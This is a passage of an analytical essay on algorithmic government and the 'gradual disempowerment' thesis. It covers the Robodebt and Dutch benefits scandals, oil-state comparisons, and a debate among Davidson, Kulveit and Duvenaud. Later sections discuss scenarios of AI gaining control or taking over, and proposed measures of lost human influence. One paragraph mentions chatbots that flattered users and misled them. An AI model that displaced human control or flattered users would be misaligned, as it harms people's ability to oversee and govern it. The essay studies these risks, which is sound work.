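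In both countries, elected politicians, courts and journalists eventually stopped the practice, so citizens hadn't lost control for good. But this took at least four years and depended on a few stubborn people. Politicians could also ignore most victims with little political risk, because few other voters ever received such a letter.

### The threat of algocracy

Both systems made bad decisions. The philosopher John Danaher asks whether good ones would be enough. An algocracy, as Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word, is a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. He doesn't mean that machines seize power, and he thinks such systems can have large benefits. His argument is short:

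1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's scope to do either.
3. That reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher adapts his argument from David Estlund's case against rule by experts, which holds that even if a small group knew best, others would be living under decisions whose reasons they couldn't assess. Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. This wastes less room than sorting by type, but nobody can find anything without the software. He fears that public administration could come to depend on software in the same way, through a series of individually sensible improvements.

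Suppose a tax office uses a model to pick people to audit, and it is right more often than the inspectors were. Danaher wouldn't think it enough to tell a woman picked for an audit that the model finds likely tax evaders. He thinks she also needs to be able to examine and challenge the factors it used. He sees three obstacles to this: companies and agencies keep their methods secret, machine-learning systems often don't produce reasons that people can understand, and each new program is built on top of many others.

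The usual reply is to give people the right to be told that an algorithm was involved, to have a hearing where they can see the evidence, and to appeal to an impartial judge. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended similar protections, along with publishing algorithms for experts to examine and having a body audit them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the explanation must tell her in plain terms how her data affected the result, and that giving her a formula isn't enough.

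Danaher doubts that such rights solve the problem. If a model can't be interpreted, a judge can't review its reasoning either. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens and judges have to trust the specialists, which brings back rule by experts. Critics answer that people already rely on experts in many areas, from drug approval to bridge design. Danaher accepts this but calls it a compromise that will get worse if the gap in knowledge between officials and citizens grows.

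Human officials can be opaque too. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami won 5% of their cases before one judge and 88% before another in the same building. Each judge could give reasons for each decision, but those reasons can't explain the gap. An algorithm that treated similar cases the same way would be fairer in that respect. Researchers can also test an algorithm on thousands of invented cases, which no judge would agree to decide.

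A more recent reply, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), argues that opacity makes government illegitimate when it leads to violations of officials' duties to the public or of the public's rights, but not by itself. The paper also argues that these standards were made for human rulers and apply with less force to algorithms, so critics of algocracy need a new basis for their case.

Robodebt supports the first half of that reply. It wasn't opaque in Danaher's sense, since Amato thought it "really obvious" that the government had averaged her income over the whole year, but understanding the mistake didn't get it corrected. For four years, she and the other victims lacked an institution that could make the government stop using the method on everyone. This suggests that the power to contest a decision matters more than understanding it, though a decision is usually harder to contest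 if you can't understand it.

### Do human reviewers correct the software?

European law has restricted fully automated decisions about people since 1995, and many governments promise that a human will check what the software suggests. The evidence on whether these checks work is mixed.

Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help. Staff could change the software's choice of group, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They may have agreed with the other choices, or had no time to think about them. Poland dropped the system in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against it.

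Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, though nobody had told them about the fault. They could see other information about the family, and apparently noticed when the score didn't match it.

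*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have made. The remaining 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Forbidding overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse.

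People may also defer no more to software than to each other. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants in all, and found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. This pattern did not appear in the last experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful.

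Reviewers seem most useful when they know something the software doesn't and have the time and authority to act on it. The Dutch officials who were given a high score with no explanation had little to check it against. A human signature on such a decision may even do harm by giving the false impression that someone had thought about it.

### Better access and newer systems

Software can also bring people help that they would otherwise miss. Belgium gives most eligible households a discount on energy automatically, so they don't have to know about it or fill in a form. During the pandemic, Togo used satellite images and mobile phone records to find poor people and send them cash, because it had no complete register of who was poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) estimate that this reduced the number of poor people wrongly left out by 4 to 21%, compared with choosing recipients by region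 or district. A full register would have done better, but Togo would have had to build one during the emergency.

Results from recent systems in richer countries vary. Amsterdam spent years designing a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and took more care over bias than almost any government before it. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported that in a live trial the model had shown new biases and done no better than caseworkers. Amsterdam had tested the model before relying on it and dropped it when it failed, whereas Australia took more than four years to stop using its own failed system.

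London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, a very low rate, although eight of the ten involved Black people. The figures can't show how many of those arrests the police would have made anyway, or whether people now avoid places such as protests for fear of the cameras.

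How companies are paid matters as much as how accurate their systems are. In January 2026, Medicare, the US health programme for older people, began a trial in six states. Companies use AI to help check whether certain treatments are necessary before Medicare pays for them. A clinician must confirm each refusal, but the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. As with Robodebt, the savings are easy to count, but the figures may never include patients who went without treatment they needed.

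### A state that needs its citizens less

In all these cases, governments still depended on the people they governed. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when that dependence ends. They argue that states' need for people's work, taxes and cooperation has pushed them to educate their citizens and give them rights, and they see AI weakening that need in three places.

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them healthy, skilled and productive. If AI does most of the work, the money will come from the profits of AI instead.
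- **Security forces.** Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government can't badly mistreat the people from whom it recruits them. Automated forces wouldn't refuse, and surveillance could let the state stop a protest before it began.
- **Law.** People write, interpret and enforce laws, and use discretion when a rule produces an absurd result. If AI did this work, the law could become too complex for citizens, and even for politicians, to follow.

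Governments would have ordinary reasons to accept each change. Software is cheap, fast and consistent, it can't be bribed, and a country that refused it might fall behind its rivals. Citizens could keep their votes and enjoy better services and less crime while gradually losing influence over what the state did.

The evidence is strongest on security. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after episodes of unrest, and that places that had bought it had less unrest afterwards. This supports the claim that a state can use AI to make protest less effective. But China was already an autocracy, so the study doesn't show that the technology would turn a democracy into one.

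Governments are only beginning to use AI to write law. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that AI would help write and amend its laws, and expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. American agencies must still publish most draft rules for comment, and courts can strike down the rules. Software can also help officials process comments. In 2025 a British government tool sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and reached nearly the same results as officials. People who write in may gain influence if such tools let agencies read every response, but they will lose influence if officials read only a summary that leaves out awkward points.

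The argument about taxes applies only if the economy first changes a great deal. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11%. Pensioners are also hard to reconcile with the argument. Most no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners keep their influence only because the state still needs the population as a whole, including the workers who expect to grow old. No state has ever been able to do without its workers, so the example of pensioners can't show whether citizens would keep their influence if a state could.

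### Is oil a good comparison?

Oil states are the closest comparison to automated administration. Their governments can fund themselves by selling oil instead of taxing their people, and political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as an example of governments that are freer to ignore their citizens. If that is right, oil should be bad for democracy.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. Kevin Tsui (2011) looked at oil discoveries, which depend partly on luck. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about what Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after 30 years.

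Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't make countries less democratic. They objected that oil countries may have been undemocratic for older reasons. Suppose one country scores 2 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, and a country without oil scores 8 throughout. Comparing the two would suggest that oil lowers the score by 6 points, even though the first country's score didn't change when it found oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800. If anything, countries became slightly more democratic as their reliance on oil and minerals grew.

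Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the long period hid a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Many governments then took over their oil industries and began to receive the money themselves, and from about that time oil did seem to help autocracies survive. If this is correct, the effect depends on who gets the income. AI profits would free a government from depending on its citizens only if it could tax the profits or own the companies. Otherwise the government would have a different problem, because the companies would hold the money.

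An experiment in the Democratic Republic of the Congo supports the proposed link between taxes and political participation. Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a city where few residents had ever paid a formal tax and the government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. People in those neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely than people in the others to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government. Taxation there gave people a reason to make demands, and a state that no longer needed taxes might face fewer of them.

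The research on oil is more informative about why autocracies last than about why democracies fail. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. If depending on AI for much of a country's revenue has similar effects, established democracies have a good chance of keeping their institutions, while people living under autocrats may find it harder to gain democratic ones. But even the richest oil state has needed people to serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and they could refuse to obey. A government that had also automated those jobs would depend less on people than any country in these studies.

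## Could these losses reinforce one another and become permanent?

In Australia and the Netherlands, courts, journalists and politicians eventually stopped harmful automated decisions that the responsible agencies had defended for years. The argument concludes that such corrections could stop working if companies, governments and culture all came to depend less on people at the same time, because none of them would then be much help against failures in the others.

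*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines humanity's control over its future as the ability to set its goals and to reset them later. It attributes past resilience to societies having many parts that failed for different reasons. Suppose markets, government and culture each have a 10% chance of coming to work against people's interests. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three happening is 0.1%. If a single cause drives all three, such as AI replacing people, that chance could be as high as 10%.

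### When a remedy moves the problem

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state influence one another whether or not this serves people, though people usually think of them as checks on each other. For example, a company can use its money to fund medical research or to mislead the public about its products. Voters can demand an end to discrimination or demand more of it. Most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI, so the same owners could profit from automation and affect what people hear about it.

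Using one system to correct another can also make people more dependent on the system doing the correcting. Suppose a woman earns $60,000 a year and pays $15,000 of it in tax. AI takes over her job, and the government taxes AI companies to pay her $45,000 a year. She has as much to spend as before, but she now depends on the government's willingness to keep paying her. The government used to lose $15,000 a year if she stopped working, and now it would save $45,000 a year if it stopped paying her.

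Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty in protecting citizens from manipulative AI content. A state that does this gains power over what citizens see. Giving citizens more direct control of the state would limit that power, but would also expose the state to any effect the content had already had on public opinion.

The paper *Position* (2026) concludes that governments should tax the use of AI models before losing the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early makes sense, since voters have more leverage while the state still needs them. But it wouldn't be enough by itself, because a later government could repeal the tax or keep the money.

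### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever. Suppose people receive all the income in an economy. If the economy then grows tenfold while their total income doubles, their share falls to a fifth, and most of what the economy makes is for someone or something else. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the states they live in.

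Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, could follow if AI companies outbid people for land and energy. If the price of necessities tripled, someone whose income had doubled could buy a third less of them than before.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, described this sequence in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He expects a possibly long and comfortable period in which services get cheaper and better, followed by competition for some scarce resource. He estimates a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. But he also said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep receiving a small share of the wealth forever. Because of that gap in the argument, the percentage is best read as a personal judgement.

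*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes depending on AI from losing power to it. A city depends on its electricity grid, but its residents can still vote out the people who run it badly.

### From attention to influence and back

Attention capture could form its own loop, though each step would depend on a different assumption. A platform profits from holding attention, spends some of the profit on political influence, gets weaker rules as a result, and then earns more from attention.

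| Link | What would have to be true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to profit | Holding people longer than they want earns more money | Strong for advertising, though users may eventually leave |
| Profit to influence | Extra money buys access or frightens opponents | Good for access, poor for elections |
| Influence to weaker rules | Lawmakers drop or delay rules they would otherwise have kept | Mixed: the EU has delayed some AI rules, but US states have kept theirs |
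| Weaker rules to profit | The rules would have cut revenue | Plausible but largely untested, because regulators have not yet forced a large platform to redesign its feed |

Even if every link holds, the gains may not compound. Suppose a weaker rule earns a company an extra $100 million. It spends 1% of that on lobbying, and each dollar of lobbying brings back $2. The next round adds $2 million and the one after that $40,000. The total is

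$100 million ÷ (1 − 0.01 × 2) ≈ $102 million,

so the loop has added only 2%. If each lobbying dollar instead brought back $2 a year for ten years, the total would be $125 million. At this rate of spending, the gains would grow without limit only if a dollar of lobbying brought back at least $100.

The numbers in this example are invented. Meta spends about 0.01% of its revenue on lobbying in Washington, far less than the 1% assumed here. Influence can therefore be profitable for a company and bad for democracy without growing uncontrollably. The calculation also leaves out opponents, who may organise in response.

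### How tobacco companies lost their protection

The American tobacco industry kept a similar loop going for decades, but its history also shows that people can break one. In 1950, researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the companies spent decades making the science look unsettled. The surgeon general confirmed the link in 1964. Congress banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from 1971, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023.

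Several things made this possible. Scientists could study smokers without the companies' permission. Insiders leaked documents, and courts forced the companies to hand over millions more, which showed how much the companies had known. State governments were paying for smokers' medical treatment and wanted the money back. Non-smokers had a reason to support restrictions once research showed that other people's smoke could harm them.

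Critics of social media have some of the same advantages, including lawsuits, internal documents and state attorneys general. But researchers often need a platform's cooperation to study its feed, and the feed may have changed by the time they publish. Critics would also lose advantages in a highly automated economy, because companies would have fewer employees who might leak documents, and a government that didn't need healthy workers would have less reason to care what a product does to them.

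The settlement also shows how a remedy can create a new dependence. The companies' payments rose and fell with cigarette sales, so the states had an interest in the industry's survival. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a judgment. More than 30 states urged the court to lower the bond because they feared the company would miss its payments to them.

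### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, thinks gradual disempowerment is convincing only if the AI is misaligned (it pursues aims its developers and users didn't intend) or if power passes from most people to the few who own and run the AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he finds little argument for the original paper's more distinctive claim, that all people could lose power even if AI did what they wanted.

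His reasons follow the paper's three systems:

- **Economy.** Wages would disappear, but people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages of their own, competition would push those down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest.
- **Culture.** People with money would still decide which culture sells. Anyone harmed by addictive content would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were flourishing.
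- **State.** A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful governments. They could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and they are few enough to agree on a response.

Davidson guesses that a future in which AI is aligned but everyone is disempowered is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks people can put off much of the work, because a slow problem leaves time to respond. He called his notes very rough, and the factor of ten is an impression.

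Jan Kulveit replied that owning capital is only as safe as the state that enforces property rights, so people who live on investments depend on the state more. Income can also belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how the money is spent. Kulveit also objected that consumers' wants come largely from culture, so whoever produces most of it can change what people are willing to pay for. He expects a government's AI to serve the institution and not its leader, because an AI that served a president personally would amount to a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist.

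Duvenaud added that workers who lose their savings can earn more, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. He also said that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson answered that this restriction would favour people allowed to invest over everyone else, including AI systems, which would again concentrate power among humans.

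David Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, objected that Davidson had considered the economy in isolation. He argued that the idea of handing power to AI as fast as possible could spread while people were still rich. He also thought leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI takes over. Rivals would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Davidson agreed that competition could shift culture in this way, but he still saw the danger as pressure to hand power to misaligned AI.

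Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, companies stop offering any other kind, and even leaders end up without honest advice. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. The experiments on flattering chatbots support the first part of this scenario, since participants preferred and trusted the chatbots that misled them about their own behaviour, but they don't show that a government facing a catastrophe would make the same choice.

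Davidson's objection seriously weakens the claim that humanity as a whole would lose power, but it does much less to weaken the claim that citizens would. If fifty people controlled the AI companies and the state, humans would still be in charge, but ordinary voters would have lost their influence.

### Did kings lose power quietly?

In response to Kulveit's example of the king, one commenter argued that kings had lost their power through violence or the threat of it. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II lost his throne after challenging it again, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power because they knew what had happened to the others. On this account, the comparable scenario is one in which AI takes some countries by force and the rest surrender, which is close to the sudden takeover that the paper sets aside.

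The same commenter saw some truth in a milder version, in which the best writers were mostly commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them were sincerely persuaded to share power. But few writers on the aristocrats' side were as witty as Voltaire. If AI makes good writing easy to produce, people who want humans to keep power could create work as engaging as their opponents' with a small fraction of the resources.

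No British monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament since 1708, and the power to do so faded without anyone abolishing it. But this happened after a civil war and a revolution had settled that Parliament would win a fight with the monarch.

Duvenaud's other example, which involves less violence, is English landowners during the Industrial Revolution. They had land, political connections and a clear view of what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. This counts against Davidson's argument about capital, because it shows that owning the old source of wealth doesn't guarantee a share of the new one. However, many landowners did buy shares in railways.

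### Would a peaceful loss be bad?

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, draws a more hopeful lesson from the aristocracy's decline. Aristocrats lost relative power, but many stayed comfortable, and most other people became much better off. He argues that people and AI systems with different goals could likewise both gain from peaceful trade. AI systems might also have interests that matter morally, in which case a future that served only humans wouldn't obviously be the best one.

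Barnett suggests that people could live off their property, as retired people do now. The law could protect them, just as it protects each person today from the far greater combined strength of everyone else. A critic asked why such laws would bind a superintelligent AI, since chimpanzees could never have kept humans out of their forests by passing a law. The critic also expected AI to invest better than people and so end up owning nearly everything.

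An example shows how both could be right. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and earn 5% a year on it, while AI systems own 10% and earn 7%. If everyone reinvests everything, people's share falls to 58% after one century and 17% after two. But their wealth grows about 130-fold in the first century. Whether that makes them better off depends on the price of land and food, and on whether anyone still enforces their property rights.

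Barnett's argument shows that people can lose relative power without being harmed. But it doesn't answer the democratic objection to a benevolent dictatorship, which is that nothing ensures the good treatment will last. Many Saudis, for example, live well but can't vote their rulers out, so they have to hope that their rulers go on treating them well. *Position* wrongly lists Saudi Arabia among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

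Duvenaud thinks people alive today should be able to decide whether to share the future with AI, and he doesn't want competition to determine the outcome instead.

### The missing resistance

All these scenarios assume that people put up little effective opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that this makes them implausible. He says the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account always makes matters worse. In the past, technological disruption has also produced feedback in the other direction, from the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI.

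Jedlička expects some groups to defend AI because their living depends on it, and others to organise against it because it has taken their work or independence. Many of the people now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere, because the EU, China and the United States regulate differently. A loss of influence in one country could therefore serve as a warning to others.

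His "social singularity" is the point when people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives. A forecast of disempowerment could then help prevent it by persuading people to act. The 2026 votes against data centres are a small example of such resistance, although voters were mostly worried about electricity and water.

Jedlička's critique lists mechanisms but offers no method for predicting which will win. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. The textile workers did fail, and Kulveit and colleagues expect surveillance and automated police to make protest less effective. If they are right, people would have to resist while the state still needed them.

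### Old trend or new break?

Some people who worry about gradual disempowerment think it began before AI. They see AI as continuing a trend in which technologies such as targeted marketing and automated trading help turn money into influence. Duvenaud thinks the break with the past will come when human work is no longer needed. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Wiblin.

The two views give different reasons to watch labour's share of national income, one of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose. Their figure of about 60% for the United States comes from the Penn World Table, an international dataset. Another common measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of US gross domestic income, is lower, at roughly half.

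The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that labour's share has fallen by ten points. The Penn World Table counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay for their work, while the lower figure covers only employees. Suppose that out of every $100 of income, employees receive $50 and self-employed people receive $12, of which $9 is pay for their work. Labour's share is then 50% if only employees are counted and 59% if self-employed people's pay is included.

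The narrow figure has been falling on and off since about 1970, so AI can't explain most of the decline. Half of national income is also far from zero, where Kulveit and colleagues expect labour's share to go. Wages may not be much of an early warning either. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before AI can do every task.

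If AI continues an old trend, today's attention capture is an early part of gradual disempowerment. It is much weaker evidence if disempowerment begins with a later break from that trend, because the attention business depends on people being useful. Advertisers pay for people's attention because those people have money to spend, usually from wages, and a company that no longer needed customers wouldn't need to keep them scrolling.

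Addictive feeds would probably exist even if people never lost control. Suppose they appear in 90% of possible futures that end in permanent disempowerment and 80% of those that don't. Seeing them should then raise the odds of permanent disempowerment by only an eighth. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that companies can pursue a measurable goal such as watch time for years after people notice that it diverges from what users want.

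### Measuring the loss

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there is no widely accepted measure of how much influence people are losing. They propose counting the groups whose agreement is enough to decide a question. For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can decide.

| Members | Deciding groups of three | All human | Without any human |
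|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing two people with AI leaves humans in the majority, but nine of the ten possible three-member majorities now include an AI. Replacing a third person lets the AI systems decide alone. In the worst case in Moon and Boudreaux's model, one fixed group decides everything, and nobody else can influence the outcome. That group could be human, so the model also covers Davidson's concern about concentration of power.

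AI can also gain influence by choosing which options people see. If software cuts fifty proposals to two before a committee of five people votes, counting their votes will miss most of the software's influence. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles.

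Figures on how many people use AI are a poor measure of disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who has AI write all her code may have gained power. The rate at which officials override AI recommendations can't by itself distinguish those who agree with good advice from those who approve everything. A better test is to slip bad recommendations into an official's work and see whether she rejects them. But even an official who notices a mistake may not act on it, for example because she fears liability.

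*The AI Power Disparity Index* is a proposal to measure differences in power over AI, much as V-Dem measures democracy. Duvenaud mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index. A small website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already collects indicators for the economy, culture and society.

The most dramatic forecast, in Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026), is that human control will end in December 2031. The index stands at 40.5 out of 100. It rose by 0.8 points in October, when its gauge of money and computing power climbed from 50.9 to 54.3 and its gauge of how much people rely on AI fell from 24.9 to 24.8. Investment in AI is worth tracking, but it doesn't measure control, and no such data can justify a forecast precise to the month.

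Moon and Boudreaux's most practical suggestion is to test whether a loss could be reversed. A benefits office could switch off its software for a week each year and have staff decide cases by hand. If they couldn't, the office would know to hire and train people while someone still remembered how to do the work.
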